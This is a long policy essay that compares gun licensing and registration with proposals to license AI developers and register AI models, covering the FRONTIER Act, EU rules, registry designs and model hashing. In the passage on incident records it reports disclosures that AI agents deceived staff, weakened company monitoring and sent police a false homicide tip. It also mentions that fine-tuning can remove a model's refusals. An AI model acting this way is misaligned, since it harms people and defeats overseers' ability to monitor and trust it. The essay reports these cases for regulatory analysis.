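Witnesses in Parliament who supported the register later attributed most of the spending to screening and licensing owners, while opponents attributed it to the register. The accounts don't show who was right, because officials told the auditors that they no longer recorded costs by activity, although the department had justified its budget that way. In 2010 the RCMP estimated that Canada would save only about $1 million to $4 million a year by no longer registering ordinary rifles and shotguns, but by then the country had already paid for the system. Anyone designing an AI scheme with several layers could avoid this argument by keeping separate accounts for each layer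 from the start.

Registration was also incomplete, but nobody knew how many guns were unregistered. In 1999, a year after applications opened, owners had registered less than 3% of an estimated seven million guns. The department then lowered its estimate of the total to 5.9 million, but by 2001 had raised it to 7.9 million. Owners eventually registered about seven million rifles and shotguns, which was either nearly all of them or only a majority, depending on the estimate of the total.

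The national association of police chiefs wanted to keep the register. Officers could check it before going to a house, use it to find the guns of someone who had just lost the right to own them, and trace a recovered gun to its current registered owner instead of its first buyer. Police consulted the firearms database more than 10,000 times a day. Critics replied that many of these searches ran automatically whenever an officer checked a name or address, so the total was a poor measure of how useful the register was. They also argued that criminals do not register their guns, and that an officer should never treat a house as safe just because the register shows no guns there.

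Both sides could point to the murder of four police officers near Mayerthorpe, Alberta, in 2005. The gunman, James Roszko, had guns despite a court order not to possess them. One was a rifle registered to another man, and that registration helped investigators find two people who had assisted Roszko.

Langmann (2012), in *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008*, found no significant benefit from Canada's successive gun laws. The 1995 Act introduced universal licensing and universal registration together, so comparing national homicide rates before and after it cannot isolate the register's effect.

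When Parliament abolished the register in April 2012, it also ordered officials to destroy the records, which they did that autumn for every province except Quebec. Quebec sued for its share of the data, which it wanted for a register of its own, but lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four in March 2015. The federal government then deleted those records too. Quebec opened its own register in 2018 and had to collect the information from owners again.

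### Guns without serial numbers

Tracing and registration both rely on manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number. People who make guns at home, from kits or with 3D printers, may leave them unnumbered. ATF calls these privately made firearms, and newspapers call them ghost guns. The agency asks police to report them through the tracing system even though it can seldom trace them. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* gives the number reported each year. The last column below compares that number with ATF's count of all guns recovered in the United States that year and submitted for tracing.

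| Year of recovery | Suspected privately made guns | All guns submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 354,195 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 404,518 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

Over the seven years, police reported 92,702 of these guns, about 3% of the total. Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, gives 4%, which is the figure one gets by dividing by the number of guns ATF traced to a buyer instead of the number submitted.

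Police have become better at recognising home-made guns, which accounts for some of the increase, but ATF believes that police recover many more than they submit. Its count also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Reports of these rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. A pistol fitted with one becomes a machine gun but keeps its serial number, so the number still identifies the pistol but no longer indicates what it can do. Fine-tuning can create a similar problem for a register of AI models.

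Home manufacture also gets around the licence, since a person to whom dealers may not sell a gun can make one instead. In 2021 investigators in Brown County, Wisconsin, found a convicted felon printing guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine. They seized several printers, memory cards with design files, and a working plastic pistol that did not set off a metal detector certified for airport security. He received 46 months in prison.

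Some evidence suggests that home-made guns replace guns from other sources. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, reports that home-made guns were especially common among crime guns in San Francisco, where legal guns are hard to buy. Owners had reported 6–8% of the state's recovered crime guns as stolen, and the researchers suggest that theft may matter less as home-made guns become easier to get.

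The federal government responded with a rule, which took effect in August 2022, that treats certain kits as firearms. Sellers of these kits must hold a licence, put a serial number on the main part, run background checks and keep records. Dealers must also put a serial number on any home-made gun they take in. Makers and owners of kits challenged the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's opinion discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a novice had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with ordinary tools. The Court held that the Gun Control Act covers at least some kits and some unfinished frames. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the justices did not decide how complete a particular product has to be to count as a firearm.

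Recoveries nearly levelled off between 2022 and 2023, after five years of rapid growth. The rule may have contributed, but one year of data is not enough to show that, and the count depends heavily on what police choose to report. The rule works where there is a seller to regulate, but someone who prints a frame from a downloaded file buys only plastic and ordinary parts, and no licensed business handles the gun.

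### Each layer alone and in combination

Licensing has stronger evidence behind it than registration, the other layer that applies before a gun leaves the shop. Studies of Connecticut, Missouri and the country as a whole all suggest that there are fewer gun homicides where the state checks buyers in advance, although the estimated size of the effect varies widely with the method used. The evidence for registration consists mostly of solved cases, police testimony and trafficking patterns, which support the claim that records help investigators more than the claim that they prevent deaths.

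Research on the third layer, permission for an activity, has mainly examined laws on carrying guns in public. Under "shall-issue" laws, officials must give a carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria, even if the applicant has no good reason to carry a gun. According to Napoletano, RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that these laws increase homicides and violent crime. This suggests that permits do more to prevent violence when officials have discretion to refuse them.

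There is less research on combinations of these measures, but one result is relevant to how a licence and a register might work together. RAND found moderate evidence that banning people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings of partners, and Napoletano reports that the evidence is stronger where the law also makes them hand over the guns they already own. An official enforcing such an order could use a register to find out which guns to ask for, though the studies did not test whether having a register affected the results.

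Webster's 25-city study remains the most direct comparison of licensing and registration together, and newer methods have not produced a firmer answer. *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (Murphy and Morral, 2026) explains that there are only 50 states and that they tend to pass related laws within a few years of each other, which leaves little data on any one law without the others. No state with generally permissive gun laws has a registration law. Researchers can therefore say very little about the effect of introducing a register before licensing.

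## Deciding which AI developers need a licence

Canadian law requires anyone who wants to own a gun to have a licence. AI law could hardly require one of everyone who trains a model, because students and small firms train harmless models every day and no agency could check them all. A licensing scheme for AI developers therefore needs a threshold. Its drafters must decide whether to base the threshold on the company, for example on how much it spends on AI, or on a model the company trains, for example on training compute.

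The United States licenses gun businesses instead of most owners, which keeps the number of licence holders manageable but leaves many private sales outside the system. A size threshold for AI companies would similarly leave smaller companies outside the system.

### Company size or model size

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for measuring the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company would owe duties for its risky activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any particular model. They leave the duties open, which could range from publishing information to constant inspections like those at a nuclear plant.

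The main complaint about training compute is that it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and performs better with more computing power at that stage. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a Californian bill of the same year.

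Compute is also hard to count. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate that data belongs in the total. It is also unclear how to count a training run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a regulator could answer each of these questions, but the answers would have to be precise, and states might answer differently. Companies could also plan their training to finish just below the threshold.

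Some risks come from a company as a whole rather than from any one model. A company may let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may have one model that carries out tasks skilfully without supervision and a weaker one that can supply unpublished facts about biological weapons, and the danger may arise only when somebody connects them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where American regulators largely supervise the institution, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, regulators approve medicines one at a time, since a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

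Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new abilities found in any of its models.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating linked companies as one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so evasion would be easy to notice. The reply is convincing, and a legislature can help by counting affiliates' spending together.

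Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with dangerous models from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders would miss much of the danger. They admit they have no very good answer. They mention strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, but worry that such controls would threaten personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international coordination. They are more confident about large investments in defending critical infrastructure.

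This objection has become stronger since they wrote, because downloadable models now trail closed ones by only months in hacking tests. The sample wording would not cover a company that built such a model for less than $1 billion a year. Like compute, spending is only an indirect measure of capability, and as training gets cheaper a fixed sum buys a more capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. This is plausible for the leaders but doesn't address the companies close behind them.

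A mixed threshold combines several tests. For example, it might cover any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spends more than a set amount. The main bill before Congress in 2026 uses a mixed threshold. Some earlier proposals would have gone further and required developers to hold a licence.

### From developer licences to filing requirements

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to manage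 risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. Congress did not enact the framework.

Later bills imposed weaker requirements. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to file safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, but not to apply for a licence. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million so that the bill would not cover progressively smaller companies as computing got cheaper. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a narrower law about transparency.

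The 2026 bills focus on the people who inspect developers. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and would require the department to get a court order to block a model. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would require its top tier of inspectors to hold licences. The FRONTIER Act would not license developers, and nothing reported about Anthropic's draft suggests that it would either.

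Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would be closer to a licence condition, though it would apply to only one company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) bases its threshold on training compute and its higher tiers on company size. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer.

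Under the bill, two higher tiers also depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development. Both totals cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates, and the test is repeated on the first day of every month. A company must meet both financial conditions to enter a tier, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added |
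|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model; reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from using its models internally |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

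The double condition lets some big spenders avoid the higher tiers. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to register, publish a framework or hire an auditor.

The bill requires large developers to register but does not license them. Although a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, it only has to pay a fee and give its names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The registration rules don't let an official refuse a complete filing because the company is careless or its owners are untrustworthy. The company has to renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transfers a frontier model to a new owner or the details change materially. The Commerce Department publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but the list doesn't identify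 their models, so it is not yet a register in the sense used in gun law.

The bill licenses only independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that assess very large developers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, may grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke it if, for example, the verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. A verifier can also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

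That is much closer to a firearm licence than anything the bill requires of developers. Canada also approves the verifiers who inspect restricted guns new to the country, but the owner there needs a licence too. Under the bill, each developer chooses the organisation that will judge it, which is a familiar weakness. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the head of Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

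The bill is not law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and had taken no further action by early September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to add language on containing models and vote on the bill that month, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

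The FRONTIER Act was still only a proposal at the start of November 2026. If it does not pass before January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Other AI bills were moving slowly too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what form their AI legislation will take.

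### A company just over the threshold

Suppose the bill is in force and a company trains a general-purpose model with 8×10^25 operations. The company has never trained anything larger. Over the past 36 months it has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI. It has no duties under the bill, because the model is below the threshold and the company's spending does not matter until it has trained or started training a frontier model.

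The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning that takes another 3×10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer. Its revenue exceeds $50 million and its spending exceeds $1 billion, which puts it in the large tier. It is far below both thresholds for the very large tier, so it does not need a licensed verifier. It must publish a safety framework, engage an auditor and register within 90 days or within a year of the bill becoming law, whichever is later.

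If the company never registers, the specific penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about half of one percent of its average annual spending on AI.

Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If a third of the later training was a failed run that the company discarded, and the regulator does not count failed runs, the total is exactly 10^26. The bill covers only models above that number, so it would not apply to the company. Instead of training the first model further, the company could also use its answers to train a second one from scratch with 3×10^25 operations. The definition does not mention computing used to produce training data, so the second model's total would probably be less than a third of the threshold, even if it had learned most of what the first could do. If the company's revenue had been $45 million, it would have owed only the lowest tier's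 duties.

Under the sample wording of Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company that spent $2 billion over three years would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion in one of those years. Spread evenly, the spending would be $667 million a year, which is below the threshold. A covered company would owe duties for the following year whether or not it had trained a large model.

The rule is less clear for a company that modifies somebody else's model. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing operations in the original training run together with those "the developer" performs later. Under a literal reading, a start-up that spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model has trained a new frontier model and must publish a report when it deploys the result. Under a narrower reading, only operations the start-up performed itself count towards making it a frontier developer. The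 literal reading could cover thousands of small firms, so Congress should settle the question in the definition.

### Capable models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that a regulator would have to rely on figures from the developer.

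Anthropic would almost certainly remain covered. "Most" implies that at least one model reached the threshold, and the bill applies to any company that has ever trained a model above it. Given its size, Anthropic would probably be in the top tier. It would have to register, publish a framework, commission an annual audit and hire a licensed verifier, who would assess its governance as well as its technical safeguards.

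Most of the bill's detailed duties apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover the models below the threshold. Anthropic could release one of these models without the public report, and its safety framework would not have to cover them. The bill treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the model is a frontier model. The government's emergency powers would not apply to the smaller models either. Some of them might still count as frontier models, because the bill includes all the training a model inherits from an earlier version, and Anthropic may count differently.

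A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations, even if it spent more than its registered competitors. Anthropic's figures show that such a company need not fall far behind. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies use it for experiments as well as for training finished models. Total spending could therefore identify a leading developer whose models all fell below the threshold, which supports the case for measuring companies.

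The bill makes the problem harder to correct because it lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they allow smaller training runs to produce dangerous models.

Congress could fix much of this by allowing changes in both directions and by extending registered developers' duties to every model about as capable as their frontier models. Extending the duties would require someone to judge capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them. This risk is smaller for registered companies, because they cannot leave the scheme by testing less and a verifier can run its own tests. For companies outside the scheme,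 the law would still need a threshold based on something they cannot avoid measuring, such as spending.

### What a fitness check would examine

A legislature that wanted to license developers would have to add a test that applicants can fail. It could adapt Canada's safety test for gun owners to AI companies, using four kinds of evidence, only some of which have a direct model in gun law.

| What to examine | Question for an AI developer | Counterpart in Canadian gun law |
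|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Could an outsider or an employee copy the weights? | None among the listed eligibility factors; a separate rule fixes where an owner keeps a restricted gun |
| Incident record | Has the company lost control of a model, and did it report this promptly? | Convictions, threatening behaviour and past court orders |
| Ownership | Who can direct the company, and do they pose a risk? | People with a specified relationship to a gun business must normally pass the safety test |
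| Key staff | Who has access to the weights or can switch off safeguards? | Employees who handle guns must normally hold personal licences |

Weight security should count most in the licensing decision, although it has the weakest counterpart in gun law. A stolen rifle is a single weapon that the police may recover, whereas someone who steals a copy of a model's weights can make any number of further copies, and the developer may not notice because it still has its own file. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights. A licensing authority would go further by testing those protections and refusing the licence if they failed.

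Much of a company's incident record comes from its own disclosures. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring during internal coding work. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. If every report counted against a licence, companies would have good reason to report less. The authority should instead consider how quickly a company reported an incident and whether it fixed the cause, and treat concealment as grounds for refusal. Gun law has no counterpart to the OpenAI case because a rifle cannot interfere with the checks on its owner.

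The bill requires privately held developers to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including people who held one in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, it requires only the names of those who own at least half. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a special class of shares, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. The company's statement might therefore name no owner. A fitness check should cover who controls the votes and appoints the directors, as well as who owns the shares.

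Personal checks on staff would be the easiest part of gun law to copy. The authority could limit these checks to people who can copy the weights or override a safeguard. The bill calls for three contact people but does not require checks on them.

The authority would also have to keep checking after it granted the licence, as Canadian firearms officers do. It would have far fewer licence holders to watch than those officers do, so it could examine each one in depth. But refusing a licence could close a company with thousands of employees and millions of customers, so an official would probably prefer to attach conditions rather than refuse. Studies of gun licensing offer little guidance here, because they measured what happened when states checked individual buyers.

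### The objection that licences are unworkable and protect incumbents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rejected developer licensing within weeks of Altman's testimony. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that governments could not stop capable models from spreading, because training them keeps getting cheaper and more people know how to do it. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, and the companies would gain more influence over their regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured strengthening society's defences against misuse.

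The argument about feasibility is strongest for models behind the frontier, and Anthropic's figures on compute strengthen it. It is weaker for the leading developers, which spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and are few enough for an agency to know by name. A licence could govern how those companies guard their weights and test their newest models, even if it could not stop others from catching up later. That would allow more time for the defensive work that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. How much more depends on how far behind other developers are.

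The effect on competition depends on who needs a licence and how hard it is to get. A threshold of $1 billion in spending exempts start-ups, and the company in the example above could pay for an audit and a registration fee with a small fraction of its budget. A licence that officials can refuse is a greater threat to a newcomer, because a delay of several months might make it miss a whole generation of models while established rivals kept operating. Those rivals would also have reason to lobby for tests that only a very large company could pass.

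Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about dependence on a few models, but draw the opposite conclusion. A fault in a system that hundreds of millions of people use can spread throughout the economy, which they regard as a reason to supervise its developer closely. The industry is already concentrated at the frontier without any licensing law, so a licence should be judged by how much concentration it would add. A legislature could limit this effect by writing the tests into the law, setting a deadline for each decision and requiring established developers to pass the same tests as newcomers. Exempting established developers would give them the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

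## Deciding what to register and how to identify a model

A register of AI models needs an equivalent of a gun's serial number. The register's designers must decide what counts as one model and then which feature of the model will link it to its entry. The main proposals concentrate on the first decision.

### What an entry would hold

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed design. Before letting the public use a model, the developer would submit its own legal name and contact details, a name for the model's family and a unique name for each version. It would report the number of weights, the training compute, the hardware, and the amount, type and origin of the training data, and state whether outsiders can download any part of the model. It would also outline how the model is built, how it protects the weights, what its tests found and how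 it watches for problems after release. Developers would check their entries twice a year.

A model would qualify if it passed any of these thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), or 10^12 weights in use at a time. The compute threshold drops to 10^23 for models that specialise in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or hacking. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to leave out every model deployed before January 2024.

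Using several thresholds makes it harder to avoid registration by staying just below one of them. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of active weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 10^11 active weights trained on 10^14 tokens would therefore take about 6×10^25 operations. It would fall below the compute threshold but would still have to be registered because of the amount of training data.

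McKernon and colleagues deliberately left licensing out of the design. They argue that safety tests and standards for AI are too immature for officials to enforce with confidence, so a register should first collect information. A government could add licences later and use the register to decide which companies need them.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) ask for less in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. Developers would disclose details of a model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. The plan would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model. Its strongest part is that customers would also be barred from using such a model's services, so a business buying access could ask its supplier for evidence of registration. McKernon and colleagues also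 want customers to check that a model is registered, and would fine developers that failed to register a percentage of their annual turnover.

This would spread the work of enforcement across thousands of companies that have no wish to break the law. It is less clear what evidence those companies could ask for. A customer with hosted access never sees the weights, so a dishonest supplier could show the registration of one model and run another. Someone who downloads a model has the file and could check it against the register if the entry included the file's hash, but McKernon and colleagues do not list a hash among the contents they recommend. Without a hash, an official who found an unlabelled copy on a seized computer would have to identify it from its size and general design.

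Customers also need to see the entry. Hadfield and colleagues want developers to disclose the details only to governments, under a duty of confidentiality that protects trade secrets. A register could meet both needs by publishing the developer's name, the model's name and version, its current status and an identifying code, while keeping the training methods, security measures and test results confidential. If the code is a hash of the model's weights, publishing it would not expose them, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

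### What the European Union and China record now

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell the European Commission about their most capable general-purpose models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Under the Act's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. If the company doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk.

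Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should give the company's estimate of the training compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3×10^25, and explain how the company arrived at it. The company should make the estimate before the main training run begins, so a notification can be due before there is a weights file to hash. To identify the finished model, a register would have to require a second filing at the end of training.

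A company may argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should not be in the class. The company's obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. Promising good safeguards does not help the argument, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection, but Article 52 sets no date for the first list. Outside estimates suggest how long it might be. Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 publicly announced models at or above 10^25 operations by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. It did not count fine-tuned versions separately. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass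 the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Even 306 is tiny compared with Canada's 1.25 million registered guns, so an agency could examine every entry by hand.

Outsiders cannot reliably compile such a list without the companies' help. When a developer had published too little about a model, Epoch AI estimated its compute from its test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, is 1.6×10^25 operations. If that is off by the same factor, the true figure is either 0.7×10^25, below the European threshold, or 3.5×10^25.

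The Commission can now demand the information because its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

China started earlier and registers algorithms and services instead. McKernon and colleagues describe rules announced in 2021 that require companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion to file the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have also had to file those services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a list of them, which had 302 entries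 by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has kept growing. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can usually complete a lighter registration with its provincial office.

Each service on the Chinese list has a filing number, and products that use the service must display the model's name and that number. This is the closest thing to a serial number that any country now uses for AI, and a customer can check it in seconds. But the number identifies a company's service, so the company can replace the underlying weights and keep the number, and a copy of the weights on a private computer displays no number. This suits a system designed mainly to control what the public reads, but it would be much less useful for tracing the origin of a set of weights.

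### When a modified model needs a new entry

Developers change their models constantly, so a register that required a new entry for every change would soon be unmanageable. OpenAI's GPT-3 family had eight models when the company first described it, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty by 2024. They propose one entry per family. The developer would file the full details again only when a new version exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, compute or training data, or in its score on a test of dangerous abilities. For smaller changes, the developer would only add the new version's name.

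A developer could be tempted to put all its models in one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every member to the requirements for the most capable one, and require all members to have the same security and the same open or closed status. Their time limits need revising. They suggest a full new filing for versions released three years after the first registration, but also a new family for anything deployed after two years, so the three-year rule would never apply.

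The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the main training run onward as part of the same model, including fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, both before and after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

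Suppose the original model took 6×10^25 operations to train. A company that fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations uses 1/2,000 of the threshold of 2×10^25, so it has no new model to notify. If the original developer never disclosed its compute and the company cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, which is a sixth of the earlier threshold.

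The European Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed number because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same examples. A fixed number would therefore catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. Even then, the modifier has to document only the modification.

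The amount of compute used to modify a model may have little to do with how dangerous the modification is. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals using far less than a third of the original compute. That might significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. The guidelines describe the one-third threshold as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still act, but a small company would have trouble predicting when it would.

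The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would take a third approach. It would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more exact criteria.

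Those criteria would have to resolve an inconsistency in how the bill uses "substantial modification". Its definition of a frontier model also applies the term to further training that adds to the compute total. Releasing the weights adds no compute, and a long fine-tuning run might not change how customers access the model. The rules should state whether further training alone can trigger a report.

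The three approaches differ when a developer publishes the weights of a model that it previously only hosted. In Europe it is still the same model. Under the American bill it has undergone a substantial modification, and McKernon and colleagues would place it in a new family because its open status has changed. The American approach suits a register best because publication changes who can use the model, although the file stays the same. Updating the existing entry would record that change without listing a second model.

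The register could then add a new entry only when someone has trained the weights further and either the model's abilities or the responsible holder has changed. Much of the content could come from the reports that the FRONTIER Act would require, which would have to be machine-readable and include the release date, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The bill would leave these reports on each developer's website, but an agency could collect them into a basic register of models.

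### File hashes and digital signatures

The simplest identifier is a hash, a code that the developer computes from the finished model file and sends to the register. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a code of 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 different values. Anyone who later finds a file can compute its hash in the same way and compare it with those on the register.

Two files with matching codes can be treated as identical, since the chance of different files matching by accident is negligible. Codes that differ don't show how much the files differ. A hash test therefore has essentially no false alarms, but it misses every altered copy, including quantised and fine-tuned ones.

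A digital signature adds the identity of whoever vouches for the file. The developer creates a pair of linked codes called keys, keeps one secret and puts the other, the public key, on the register. It hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in one document and signs the list with the secret key. A customer uses the public key to check the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If both checks succeed, the holder of the secret key approved exactly these files.

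Developers can sign models with existing software. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. A signature protects an honest customer against a tampered download, but it does little to identify a copy that somebody wants to hide, because anyone can delete the signature and the model will still work normally. Signatures are also less useful to customers of hosted models, who have no file to check.

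### Counting entries for seven files

Suppose a developer trains a base model, which continues text, and fine-tunes it into a chat version. The developer then makes three quantised files of the chat version for computers with different amounts of memory. Two partner companies each fine-tune the chat version for their own customers. If each version is a single file, there are seven files, each with a different hash.

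The number of register entries depends on the rule. The table assumes that the base model took more than 10^26 operations to train, that all versions have the same open or closed status, and that each partner used far less than a third of the original compute.

| Rule | Entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per file | 7 | Every file has its own hash |
| One entry per separately trained model | 4 | Base, chat and two partner versions; the quantised files go under the chat version |
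| Model family, as McKernon and colleagues propose | 1 | The developer files the base model in full and adds the others by name, if partners' versions count as part of the family |
| European Commission guidelines | 1 | The developer's five files are one model, and the partners' changes are too small to create another |
| FRONTIER Act list | 0 | The list names developers |

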